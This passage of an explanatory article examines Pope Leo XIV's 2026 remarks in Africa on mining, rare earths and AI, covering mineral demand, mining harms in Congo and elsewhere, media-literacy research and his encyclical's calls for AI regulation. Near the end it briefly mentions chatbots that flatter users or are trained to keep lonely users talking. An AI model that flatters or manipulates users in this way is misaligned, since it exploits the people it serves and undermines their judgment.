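| South Africa | None | 860,000 tonnes of reserves; Rainbow Rare Earths plans to recover rare earths from old phosphate waste at Phalaborwa |
| Mozambique | None listed | Altona's project won technical support backed by Washington in February 2026 |
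| Angola | None listed | Pensana began building a mine at Longonjo in 2025 |
| Malawi | None listed | Lindian Resources is developing the Kangankunde deposit |

Several of these projects are years old, and a company can list a deposit on its website for a decade without producing anything from it. Output can also rise fast, as it did in Madagascar, though the extra 1,300 tonnes there are only about 0.3% of the world total.

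New African mines would still depend on refineries elsewhere. By 2035, mining projects already announced outside China could supply nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year, but the IEA counts less than 40,000 tonnes of refining and separation capacity, mainly in Malaysia and the United States. There is only about 18,000 tonnes of capacity to make metals, alloys and magnets. An African country could therefore mine the rare earths while other countries do the better-paid work of separating the metals and making magnets.

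The survey doesn't list Cameroon as a producer or as a country with reserves. Cameroon has large bauxite deposits, and a cobalt and nickel deposit at Nkamouna in the east that companies have studied for years without mining it. Bauxite contains gallium, but whoever refines the ore gets the gallium. The students who heard Leo in Yaoundé therefore had no rare-earth mine in their own country, though some of them come from places nearer to the copper and cobalt of Central Africa.

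### Is the AI boom causing this mining?

AI accounts for little of the demand for cobalt. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025, which should have made cobalt scarcer if AI needed a lot of it, but the market was oversupplied. Congo's government banned cobalt exports in February because of the surplus and low prices, then replaced the ban with quotas in October. Mining.com reported that the country's shipments fell by almost 80% over the year, to 44,500 tonnes. Battery makers are the biggest buyers of cobalt, and their decisions affect Congo far more than the number of AI servers does.

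AI accounts for a small part of the demand for copper. Congo's copper boom began long before chatbots were widely used, and it would almost certainly continue without them. But even a small source of demand can matter when a metal is scarce. The IEA expects existing and announced mines to fall about 25% short of the copper the world will need in 2035. With supply that short, an extra half a million tonnes of demand pushes up the price and makes it easier to finance the next mine, which may be in Congo or Zambia. Those mines often produce cobalt as well, even when cobalt is not scarce.

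Tantalum is the mineral most likely to link AI directly to African miners. The world produces only about 2,500 tonnes a year, so a few hundred tonnes of new demand would be significant. Argus' *Ta prices surge on capacitor demand, tight supply* (2026) reported that the price of tantalum ore rose 43% between the start of the year and 19 February. Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026) reported that by mid-March the price was at its highest in more than two decades.

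That rise happened because capacitor makers were buying more and a landslide had disrupted Rubaya, a major Congolese mine in rebel-held territory. AI servers probably account for some of the extra orders, but phones, cars and aircraft also contain tantalum capacitors, and the IEA's estimate for data centers doesn't cover tantalum. Multiplying the amount of tantalum in a typical AI server by the number of servers sold would largely show how much of the demand is due to AI.

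Forecasts for 2030 differ mainly because nobody knows how many data centers companies will build. In 2025 the IEA compared published scenarios for data centers' electricity use in 2030, and the highest was nearly seven times the lowest. Its own central forecast barely changed in the 2026 update, so the 2025 mineral estimates are still a reasonable guide. The agency now thinks that shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment make the highest forecasts for the next few years less likely, but that demand could exceed its projections after 2030.

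The amount of metal in each data center could also change. If 800-volt systems become standard, a megawatt of computing will need less copper in its power cables. Solid-state transformers, which companies have barely started to sell, use about 70% less material than ordinary ones. They also depend on power electronics that often contain gallium, almost all of which comes from China. Part of the saving in copper, some of which comes from Africa, would therefore come with more demand for gallium.

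## What does the mining do to people and land in Africa?

Mining in Africa has buried diggers alive, put acid into rivers and helped pay for a rebel army. Most of the documented harm comes from mining copper, cobalt, coltan and gold. Leo named rare earths in Yaoundé, but Africa produces so few that the best-measured damage from mining them is in China and Myanmar. AI adds to demand for some of Africa's minerals but accounts for little of the cobalt trade.

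### "Raw materials and rare earths"

In the official text from the Holy See Press Office, Leo's complaint about mining concerns the digital revolution as a whole. He said Africa knows that revolution's attractions but also the "environmental and social devastation" that comes from a "relentless pursuit of raw materials and rare earths". He then told the students, "Do not look the other way." He turned to AI only in the next paragraph, so his complaint also covers phones, batteries and ordinary computers.

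The Croatian text of Leo XIV's address has "rare metals" instead of "rare earths", and calls the search for them greedy rather than relentless. The Holy See's Arabic text has a phrase that can mean either rare metals or rare minerals. People often use "rare metals" loosely to include cobalt and tantalum, which would suit Africa much better than the seventeen rare earths do. If the Vatican drafted the speech in French, the French wording matters most. *Terres rares* would support the English version, while *métaux rares* would suggest that the English translator narrowed the meaning. The Italian text could also help.

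In a report on Channels TV, AFP linked the sentence to cobalt, saying the AI boom is "largely reliant" on the metal for data servers. That greatly overstates how much cobalt AI needs. AFP also says that competition for cobalt, copper, lithium and coltan has fed three decades of violence in eastern Congo, but most of the country's copper and cobalt is in the south, hundreds of kilometers from the main fighting. Armed groups in the east get part of their money from coltan, tin, tungsten and gold. The two regions have different problems, so a remedy for one may not help the other.

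### What Leo said about extraction on the rest of the journey

Leo spoke about natural resources at several other stops, usually more bluntly than at the university.

| Date in April | Place | Leo's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Bamenda, Cameroon | People who rob the land put much of the profit into weapons |
| 18 | Luanda, Angola | A "logic of extractivism" causes deaths and disasters |
| 20 | Saurimo, Angola | People exploit the vulnerable |
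| 21 | Malabo, Equatorial Guinea | New technology speeds up speculation on raw materials, and the exploitation of oil and minerals often drives wars |

Leo XIV's claim about profits and weapons in *Meeting for Peace with the Community of Bamenda* (2026) is wrong in general, because mining companies mostly spend their profits on dividends, debts and new mines. It also doesn't describe the local war well. Fortune reports that a US jury convicted two people in December of conspiring to send money and equipment to the separatists, and that Belgium arrested four more suspects in March. This suggests that donors abroad are an important source of funds. The claim fits some rebel groups in eastern Congo much better.

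allAfrica's *Pope Leo XIV Slams Exploitation of Africa During Cameroon Visit* reports that he criticized outsiders that day for plundering the continent for profit, but also urged Cameroon's government to root out corruption.

Leo's strongest words on the subject are in his Luanda speech, published by the Holy See Press Office. Critics use the term "extractivism" for an economy built on taking raw materials out of a country and leaving little behind. Leo said powerful interests claim Angola's riches "even within your own country". He could have meant foreigners working in Angola, but he probably also meant Angolan businesspeople and politicians, since he later spoke of forms of slavery imposed by a wealthy elite.

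*Pope Leo, in Angola, decries ‘despots’ who exploit resources, make false promises* (McElwee, 2026), a Reuters report, joined two separate passages. It says the pope attacked despots who promise wealth and don't deliver it, but in the official text the despots appear two paragraphs after extractivism, in a passage about rulers who want their people sad and obedient. AFP had similarly combined separate remarks on corruption and mining the day before.

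Two days later, Leo said Mass in Saurimo, a city in Angola's diamond region. Aleteia (2026) reports that he denounced those who exploit the vulnerable but also warned his listeners about the deceptions of wealth.

In Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, Leo came closest to repeating the Yaoundé sentence. In the official Vatican text (2026), he said rapid technological change had "accelerated speculation regarding raw materials", apparently at the expense of nature, local communities, workers and public health. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV in Equatorial Guinea warns against profaning God’s name* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "exploitation" of oil and minerals often drives armed conflict. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope criticizes colonization of Africa's minerals as he arrives in Equatorial Guinea* (2026) uses the harsher word "colonization". Spanish is an official language of the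 country, so the difference may come from translation.

With his hosts in Malabo, Leo stopped short of the direct criticism he had made earlier in the trip, according to USCCB's *With outcries against corruption throughout Africa, pope softens speech* (2026). President Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, and the country's oil has made his family very rich.

Francis had made the same case more forcefully in Kinshasa on 31 January 2023. He told Congo's leaders that "economic colonialism" had replaced the political kind, and said, "Hands off Africa!" Leo had also been more specific in October 2025 than he was in Yaoundé, when he told a gathering of popular movements that coltan mining in Congo depended on paramilitary violence, child labor and displacement.

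### How rare earths pollute water

Rare earths are hard to separate, so producing them takes a lot of chemicals. In a typical hard-rock mine, workers crush the ore, concentrate the useful minerals and treat them with strong acid or alkali at high temperature. They then dissolve the treated material and pass the solution through tanks of organic solvents. Each tank separates neighboring elements only slightly, so a plant may need hundreds of tanks, and the process uses large amounts of acid.

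The ore often contains radioactive thorium and uranium, which end up in the waste. If the waste pond leaks, they can reach groundwater along with the acid and dissolved metals. According to a much-quoted estimate from the Chinese Society of Rare Earths, producing one tonne of rare earths at Baotou, in northern China, left about 75 cubic meters of acidic wastewater and a tonne of radioactive residue. The estimate is old, and modern plants can produce less waste.

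In southern China and Myanmar, miners get rare earths from clay without digging out the whole hill. They drill holes in the hill and pour in a solution of ammonium sulfate. The ammonium replaces the rare earths on the surface of the clay, and the liquid carries the metals down to collection pools. Some of the liquid escapes into streams and wells. The wet slopes can collapse, and workers clear the forest above them to reach the holes.

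In 2012, Chinese officials estimated that cleaning up the rare-earth mines around the city of Ganzhou would cost 38 billion yuan, then about six billion dollars. Much of this mining later moved across the border to Myanmar. Using satellite pictures, the campaign group Global Witness counted about 2,700 collection pools at almost 300 sites in Kachin State by March 2022. In 2025, Thai officials found arsenic above the national limit of 0.01 milligrams per liter in the Kok and Sai rivers, which flow from another part of Myanmar. New mines upstream are the main suspected source, but some of them are gold mines, so the tests alone don't show how much of the arsenic comes from rare-earth mining.

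Africa has no case as well documented as these. The closest is in Madagascar, where Rio Tinto mines sand for titanium and recovers monazite, a rare-earth mineral, as a by-product. A 2019 study for the Andrew Lees Trust, a charity critical of the mine, reported uranium and lead in nearby water at dozens of times the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines. Rio Tinto says these metals occur naturally in the area. Measurements from before the mine opened would best settle the dispute.

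Bryan Harris, who advises international mining companies in Latin America, said that processing rare earths can be extremely dirty and can contaminate water unless someone monitors the companies and enforces the rules (Biller and Winfield, 2026, *The pope knows Peru's mines firsthand*).

### Copper, cobalt and acid

The evidence of environmental damage is much stronger for Africa's copper and cobalt mines. Many copper ores contain sulfides, which form sulfuric acid when mining exposes them to air and water. Processing plants also use sulfuric acid to dissolve copper and cobalt out of the rock. The leftover mud goes into a pond behind a dam, usually an earth bank, which has to hold for decades after the mine stops making money.

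On 18 February 2025, a dam of this kind collapsed at a Chinese-owned copper mine, Sino-Metals Leach Zambia. Acidic waste poured into a stream that feeds the Kafue River, killing fish and crops. The authorities shut off the water supply to Kitwe, a city of about 700,000 people. Early reports put the spill at 50 million liters, which would weigh roughly 50,000 tonnes. Drizit, a South African firm that Sino-Metals hired to assess the damage, later estimated 1.5 million tonnes, about thirty times as much. Sino-Metals disputed the estimate and ended Drizit's contract.

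Most of the health evidence comes from small but worrying studies in Congo. In 2018 Célestin Banza Lubaba Nkulu, Benoit Nemery and colleagues published a comparison of people in Kasulo, a neighborhood of Kolwezi where residents dig for cobalt under their own houses, with people living nearby. Children in Kasulo had about ten times as much cobalt in their urine and more signs of DNA damage. The study covered only 72 people, 32 of them children, and DNA damage doesn't always lead to disease.

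Some of the same scientists later compared 138 newborns with birth defects in Lubumbashi with 108 healthy ones. The odds of a defect were about 5.5 times higher when the father worked in mining. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 25, so the study is evidence of a link between fathers' mining work and birth defects but doesn't measure its strength precisely.

### Deaths and child labor in Congo

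Many Congolese mine by hand, without an engineer or a license. Their tunnels flood and collapse, and nobody keeps a full count of the dead. In a 2016 report on cobalt, Amnesty International found news reports of at least 80 deaths underground in southern Congo between September 2014 and December 2015. The true figure was almost certainly higher, since many accidents never make the news. These are some of the worst recent accidents:

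| Date | Mine | Mineral | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Kamoto, near Kolwezi | Copper and cobalt | At least 43 |
| November 2025 | Kalando, Lualaba province | Copper and cobalt | At least 32 |
| January 2026 | Rubaya, North Kivu | Coltan | More than 200 |

The people who died at Kamoto had entered a site owned by a subsidiary of the mining company Glencore. At Kalando, a makeshift bridge gave way under a crowd. The government's small-scale mining agency said gunfire from soldiers guarding the site had caused a panic. Officials appointed by the rebels who hold the Rubaya area gave the figure for deaths there and said children and market women were among the dead.

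The commonly cited figure of 40,000 children working in the mines of southern Congo is a UNICEF estimate from 2014. It includes children mining minerals other than cobalt and is too old to describe the situation today. Children told Amnesty that they worked up to 12 hours a day carrying, washing and sorting ore, for one or two dollars. Many were trying to earn their school fees.

People also lose their homes to industrial mines. In 2023 Amnesty and the Congolese group Afrewatch described forced evictions around Kolwezi, where an open-pit copper and cobalt mine has been expanding into a district of about 39,000 people. Residents complained that the compensation was too low to buy a similar house elsewhere.

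### Who earns money from Rubaya?

M23, a rebel group that UN investigators say Rwanda supports, took the town of Rubaya on 30 April 2024. The mines around it produce roughly 15% of the world's tantalum. In December 2024, the UN Group of Experts, which investigates violations of the sanctions on Congo, estimated that the rebels made at least $800,000 a month by taxing the production and trade of coltan there. Three months earlier, the head of the UN mission had put the figure at about $300,000 a month, so the estimates are rough.

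The experts also reported that smugglers had taken at least 150 tonnes of coltan into Rwanda, where it was mixed with local ore. Rwanda denies backing M23 and says it has its own mines. If the experts are right, some of the tantalum in Rwanda's export figures is Congolese.

About seven million people were displaced inside Congo by late 2024, most of them by fighting in the east. Minerals are one cause of the war, along with disputes over land and citizenship, the aftermath of the Rwandan genocide and the weakness of the Congolese state.

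*This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), by the economist Nicolas Berman and colleagues, compared the same African districts before and after changes in world mineral prices, which local fighting seldom affects. Violence increased in mining districts when the price of their mineral rose. This supports Leo's remark in Malabo that minerals often drive conflict, although higher prices could explain at most a quarter of the average level of violence across the continent from 1997 to 2010.

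### Mining damage in Cameroon

Cameroonians know this kind of harm mainly from gold mining, which has little to do with AI. Fortune reports that Chinese companies now have a large presence in the eastern gold regions, although French and English firms had long dominated the country's extraction industry. Companies there strip the soil with excavators and wash it in the rivers. Many leave without filling in the pits, although the law requires them to. Rain turns the pits into deep ponds where children and cattle drown. Villagers also dig for leftover gold in the pits' unstable walls, and in December 2017 a collapse at Ngoe-Ngoe killed nine people. FODER, a Cameroonian environmental group, recorded dozens of deaths at gold sites that year.

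Cameroon isn't collecting the taxes it is owed on much of this gold. It officially exported about 22 kilograms in 2023, while its trading partners recorded imports of about 15 tonnes from Cameroon. Some of the difference may be gold from neighboring countries that traders relabeled, but a gap that large is hard to explain without smuggling and officials who let it happen.

### What the mines bring

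Hand mining provides cash to people who have few other ways to earn it. Researchers often estimate that Congo has 150,000 to 200,000 small-scale cobalt miners, and perhaps two million Congolese dig for minerals of all kinds. Industrial mines employ far fewer people per tonne of metal, but they pay taxes.

Congo's 2018 mining law lets the government charge a 10% royalty on minerals it considers strategic, including cobalt. The central government should get 50% of the royalty, the province 25%, the local authority 15% and a fund for future generations 10%. If the local share reaches clinics and schools, people living near the mine have a reason to want it there.

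Mining can make families richer and sicker at the same time. Jan von der Goltz and Prabhat Barnwal compared households near mines with others slightly farther away in 44 developing countries. Families close to the mines owned more, but women were more likely to have anemia and children were more likely to be stunted near mines that release heavy metals.

Angola has oil and diamonds, yet many of its people are very poor. Economists call it the "resource curse" when a country's natural resources fail to benefit its people. A government that gets its money from a few oil or mining companies depends less on taxes from ordinary people, so it has less reason to keep them satisfied.

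Many African governments want to refine minerals themselves because refined metal sells for more and refining jobs pay better. Zimbabwe banned exports of raw lithium ore in 2022, and Namibia did the same for several unprocessed minerals, including rare earths, in 2023. But refining also produces most of the acid and much of the radioactive waste. A country that refines minerals without inspectors who can shut down a plant could end up with pollution like Baotou's.

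Ilan Goldfajn, the head of the Inter-American Development Bank, made a similar case to the pope in June. According to Biller and Winfield, he argued that rare-earth mining could benefit Latin America if countries add value locally and enforce labor and environmental standards. The bank has about $4 billion of critical mineral projects in preparation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Leo has reason to be skeptical because he spent two decades in Peru, partly in regions with large copper and gold deposits.

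### Do tracing schemes work?

A 2010 US law requires listed companies to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold might finance armed groups in or around Congo. The European Union has had similar rules for importers since 2021, but neither the US law nor the EU rules cover cobalt.

To meet such rules, many companies rely on ITSCI, a scheme run by the tin and tantalum industries. Agents at an approved mine weigh each bag of ore, close it with a numbered tag and write the number in a logbook. A second tag goes on when a trader processes the ore, and the smelter checks the numbers. The first tag is the weak point, because if an agent sells tags or puts them on ore from somewhere else, every later check will confirm a false origin.

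Global Witness reported in 2022 that this was happening on a large scale. In one area of South Kivu, it found that up to 90% of the tagged minerals in early 2021 had not come from approved mines. ITSCI rejected the findings, but the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body that audits smelters, stopped recognizing the scheme later that year. ITSCI suspended its work around Rubaya after M23 took the town. This kept its tags off the rebels' ore in Congo but did not stop smugglers from carrying the ore into Rwanda.

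Strict rules can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. After the US law passed, many buyers avoided Congolese minerals altogether and Congo's government banned mining in the east for six months, so miners lost income. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea found that infant deaths in villages near the affected mines rose by at least 143%, probably because families had less money for food and medicine.

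### Foreign companies, local officials or buyers?

Who is responsible depends on the harm. When a waste dam fails, the company that built and ran it is mainly responsible, followed by the inspectors who allowed it to operate. At Rubaya, M23 and the people who smuggle its ore are most to blame. Child labor has more to do with poverty and school fees, though the traders who buy from children do so knowingly.

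Corruption involves the people who pay bribes as well as the officials who take them. In 2022 Glencore pleaded guilty to bribery schemes in several countries, including Congo, Cameroon and Equatorial Guinea. The US Treasury says Congo lost more than $1.36 billion between 2010 and 2012 because officials sold mining assets too cheaply to companies linked to the Israeli businessman Dan Gertler, who denies wrongdoing. Leo was right to criticize both outsiders and African governments, and news stories that reported only his attacks on foreigners left out his criticism of those governments.

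The Vatican has put more emphasis on customers in rich countries. A guide to mining from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (2025), the Vatican department for social questions, repeats Francis's argument that the south suffers pollution and loss of land to meet demand in the industrialized north. That is less true than when Francis wrote it in 2015. Chinese companies now own many of Congo's cobalt mines and refine most of the cobalt, and Chinese drivers buy the most electric cars.

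Technology companies have some responsibility, but courts have been reluctant to enforce it. Congolese families whose children died or were seriously injured in cobalt mines sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla in the United States. In March 2024, an appeals court ruled that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies part of a venture with the people who exploited the children. Alphabet and Microsoft are also among the biggest builders of data centers. For their AI business, tantalum is a better place to start than cobalt, because AI servers use it in their capacitors and much of the supply comes from one rebel-held district. The companies could require capacitor makers to name their smelters and publish where each smelter's ore comes from. Instead of leaving the country, they could also pay for independent checks at Congolese mines outside rebel control.

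## What does the pope want done about AI?

In Yaoundé, Leo proposed education as the remedy. He has since called for strong regulation, asked developers to put the common good before profit and, in October, called for international institutions that can hold the builders of AI to account. He has left most of the design of these rules and institutions to others. Several of the laws closest to what he wants predate his encyclical.

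### Lessons in money and power

In Yaoundé, Leo called for a "humanistic formation" that would reveal the money, bias and power behind digital systems. According to the Holy See Press Office text, he gave Catholic universities "a responsibility of the highest order" for this, because they shape "minds capable of discernment and hearts ready for love and service".

His list suggests a syllabus, though he did not describe one. A class in Yaoundé could take a popular chatbot and find out how its maker earns money, which languages dominate its training material, and who decided which questions it will not answer. Students would better understand why the chatbot responds as it does, but they would not necessarily be better at checking its answers.

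Few people in the region will study at this university, but Leo would probably answer that its students will become officials, managers and priests whose decisions affect everyone else. Educating them helps with regulation, since a country needs civil servants who understand what they regulate, but it helps less with rumors and fear, because the people who most need good judgment about a rumor are the ones who receive it.

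### Does this kind of teaching work?

A humanities education doesn't by itself make people good at judging what they read online. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared the main association of American pediatricians with a small group that had split from it over adoption by gay couples. All the fact-checkers judged the main association more reliable, but only half of the historians did. The historians tended to stay on the page and read it closely, while the fact-checkers soon left it to search for what others said about each group.

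Students can learn this habit, called lateral reading, in a few hours. In a later field study of 499 American high school students, those who had six lessons in it improved more than those in their usual classes. A 2024 review by Guanxiong Huang and colleagues combined 49 experiments on media literacy teaching and found an average benefit of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The effect on belief in false claims was smaller, at 0.27.

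Results from poorer countries matter more for Cameroon, and they are mixed. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved readers' ability to tell mainstream news from false news by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians online, but had no effect in a sample from rural India. During the 2019 election, Sumitra Badrinathan gave people in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, an hour of teaching at home. On average it made no difference to the 1,224 participants, but supporters of the ruling party got worse at recognizing false stories that favored their side.

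A longer course, also in Bihar, did much better. Priyadarshi Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with more than 13,500 teenagers in 583 villages, half of whom took a series of classes on misinformation over several months. These students became better at separating true claims from false ones and were still better at it four months later. Their parents improved too. The studies also differed in whom they taught, and teenagers in a classroom may be easier to teach than adults during an election. Still, the comparison suggests that Leo was right to ask for a "demanding educational effort".

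People who don't attend university can also learn to spot misinformation. In South Africa, Jeremy Bowles and colleagues sent participants regular fact-checks over WhatsApp for six months. Afterwards, participants were better at recognizing false claims they hadn't seen before, especially if they received the fact-checks as short texts.

None of these courses was mainly about commercial motives, which Leo wanted students to see. The nearest test of that idea is a study by Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa, in which teenagers in Texas read about how food companies manipulate young people into eating badly. Over the following three months, boys in this group bought about 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks at school than boys who had an ordinary lesson on nutrition. Girls did about equally well with either lesson. Teenagers hate being manipulated, and a teacher could use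 the same resentment by explaining how an app holds their attention. It is an open question whether this would work as well against a chatbot that flatters them.

Such teaching could also produce more people like Paul, the cousin who dismisses any video that hurts his side. In a 2024 study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues found that media literacy tips and fact-checks made people less likely to believe false claims but also less likely to believe true ones. The American researcher danah boyd warned in 2018 that teaching students to question every source can leave them with nothing to trust. Leo's program is open to this objection because it trains students to look for hidden interests. Everyone has interests, including good newspapers and the Catholic Church, so students also need to learn when to believe someone.

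These experiments measured whether people could tell true claims from false ones, and the Texas study counted snacks. None measured whether students came to care more about truth or became more willing to talk to an opponent, which is the larger part of Leo's remedy.

### From the classroom to the encyclical

Leo signed his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* four weeks after the speech, on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published the encyclical on 25 May. Leo attended the launch, although popes have usually left such events to cardinals and experts.

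A Vatican News summary of the letter, in Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, presents it as an appeal to build for the common good and to "remain human", and cites paragraph 16 for the hope that the world will recognize the human heart as the place where God wants to live. The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a page from the department for social questions, describes human dignity as the standard for steering technical progress. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports two demands that a government or company could act on. Leo called for robust regulation, and he wanted developers to work for the common good rather than for profit.

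At the launch, Leo XIV (2026) explained in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* what had led him to write it. He had heard from engineers who hoped to relieve suffering, and from parents and teachers worried about the young. Others had told him about weapons that hardly anyone can control and algorithms that block access to healthcare, jobs and security because of prejudiced data.

This is a different list of harms from the one he gave the students 38 days earlier.

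| Subject | Yaoundé, 17 April | Launch address, 25 May |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Weakens when simulation becomes the norm | Technology can weaken "our critical sense"; no mention of simulation |
| Conflict | Spreads through bubbles, fear of others and lost dialogue | Peace is at risk when people's critical sense weakens; no mention of bubbles |
| Unfair power | Education should expose bias and power | Biased algorithms already deny people care and work |
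| War | Violence as the last step in the sequence | AI is "dramatically changing how war is waged" |
| Mining | "Relentless pursuit of raw materials and rare earths" | No mention of mines; a reference to the "cries of the poor and the earth" |
| Remedy | Humanistic education | Public control, cooperation and moral responsibility |

The launch address is easier to defend than the Yaoundé speech in one respect, because people can show that a hospital's software denied them treatment or that an autonomous weapon killed somebody, whereas the effect of simulation on a whole society is very hard to measure. Leo's claim about conflict was weaker than before. He told the audience that "when technology weakens our critical sense, peace itself is at risk", but didn't explain how one leads to the other. He had explained this in Yaoundé, though an editor cut the explanation from AFP's report.

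Simulation did come up at the launch, in a speech by Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for social questions. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* quotes him as saying that human beings always go beyond their achievements, their data profiles and "any possible technical simulation". Czerny was describing what people are, whereas Leo had talked in Yaoundé about what happens to them.

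### What would it mean to disarm AI?

Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and admitted that he had picked a strong word to get attention. He compared disarming AI to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He wanted to free AI from "logics" that turn it into an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death". He also said that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone, so he was not asking anyone to abolish it.

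The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Leo's case in principle, but AI would be harder to inspect. International inspectors can check a country's nuclear program because uranium and plutonium are scarce, physical and easy to detect. An AI model is a file that a company can copy in minutes, and it can use the same copy to plan a vaccination campaign or choose bombing targets. Inspectors could count the specialized chips in data centers, but the count would not reveal how people use the software, which is Leo's main complaint.

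A regulator would therefore have to decide what "disarm" means in each case. For a weapon, it could mean that a person with enough time and information must approve each attack. For hiring software, it could mean tests for bias and a right to appeal. For a chatbot, it could mean a ban on training it to keep lonely users talking as long as possible. Of these, only the chatbot rule would do much about the harms Leo described in Yaoundé.

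The Vatican's experience with trying to ban nuclear weapons is also discouraging. In 2017 the Holy See was one of the first to ratify the UN treaty that bans them. No country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

### New demands since the summer

Leo has returned to AI every month or so since the launch, and each audience has heard a somewhat different request.

| Date | Audience | Main point |
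|---|---|---|
| 21 August | Catholic legislators | Algorithms are a new form of domination, and AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" |
| August | Experts in public administration | Do not leave decisions about life to machines |
| September | A conference in Rome | Innovation should serve human dignity and the common good |
| 28 September | Journalists on the flight from France | Take warnings of catastrophe seriously |
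| 30 October | AI researchers at the Vatican | Build institutions that put known principles into practice |
| 2 December | Nobel Peace Prize laureates | Help to make AI "an instrument of peace" |

In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to participants in the meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) told the legislators that they were reflecting on "one of the defining questions of our age". They were the right audience for specific requests because they can introduce bills. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) has "economic colonialism" in its headline and also mentions a warning that AI threatens the family. Francis had used the phrase "economic colonialism" about minerals in Kinshasa in 2023, and Leo extended it to software.

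The phrase fits some of what AI companies do in Africa. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than two dollars an hour reading descriptions of abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train its systems to filter it out. They worked in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama, so Kenyan labor law was one possible remedy. "Colonialism" less exactly describes the situation of a student in Yaoundé who uses a free chatbot to prepare for an exam, because the student depends on a foreign company but gets something valuable from it. A legislator would need to protect the workers without cutting off the student's access to the chatbot.

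The appeal to the Rome conference added little to this, judging by The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*, since hardly anyone opposes human dignity. The pope's warning to the experts in administration, reported in Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI*, has more force because he tells officials what not to do. But it is still hard to say where such decisions begin. Someone who loses a disability payment may die without it, even though the program that made the decision wasn't choosing whom to kill.

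On the plane in September, Leo told reporters that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*). By then people were arguing publicly about whether to halt AI development. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) notes that the pope had been talking about a pause long before that month's "pandemonium".

### Standards, oversight and accountability

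Leo made his most practical request on 30 October, when he told AI researchers that the principles were already known and that the challenge was to identify international institutions to apply them. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and get a remedy for any harm. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists five considerations in the address, and the Associated Press reported that Leo called identifying these institutions the "most urgent" one.

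Suppose a lender's app refuses a loan to a market trader in Douala. A shared standard would limit the information the lender may use and how often the software may be wrong. Independent oversight would let someone outside the company test the software, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's home region. Accountability would mean the trader gets a reason, can ask a person to review the decision and receives compensation if the app made an error.

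This arrangement works for the trader, who can complain about a refused loan. The harms Leo described in Yaoundé don't produce such clear cases. Nobody can file an appeal over their country's weakened judgment, and a person who has withdrawn into a bubble may be happy there. An overseer would have to look for these harms rather than wait for complaints.

The European Union has two laws with similar aims. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that makes someone slightly more stubborn in a family quarrel is unlikely to meet that standard. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use personal profiles. This seems close to what Leo wants, though the feed experiments described earlier suggest that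 demoting insults and outrage reduces hostility more.

Public tests would probably achieve more. A shared standard could require companies to test whether a new chatbot flatters its users or a new ranking system makes people more hostile, and to publish the results before release. Companies would then have a reason to improve their scores, and Leo's successors would know whether the problem was getting worse.

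The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that wants much stricter limits on AI, co-hosted the October meeting. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the laboratories continued. Leo's emphasis on institutions makes sense given that failure, because when competing companies are asked to stop, each has a reason to wait for the others.

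### "Tools, not persons"

Leo also told the researchers that machines are tools, not persons, and should have no legal status. In Yaoundé he had not discussed the status of machines.

One practical argument for his position is that if the law treated software as a person, the company that built it could try to shift the blame for any damage it caused. The software would have no money to pay compensation, and prison would not deter it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots, partly to settle who pays for the harm they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter opposing the idea, and the AI Act does not include it.

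The slogan doesn't settle the matter, though, because the law already treats companies as persons for some purposes, and nobody thinks a company has a soul. A legislature could give software agents a narrow legal status, say for signing contracts, and still make their owners pay for every mistake. Most legal systems protect animals from cruelty without treating them as persons, so a future AI that could suffer might deserve some protection without being a person. Leo's rule is sensible for today's products but would be harder to defend if there were good evidence that a machine could suffer.

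He added that nobody should delegate life-or-death decisions to machines. Few people object to this in principle, but an officer with five seconds to approve a target that a computer chose is barely deciding anything. A rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs.

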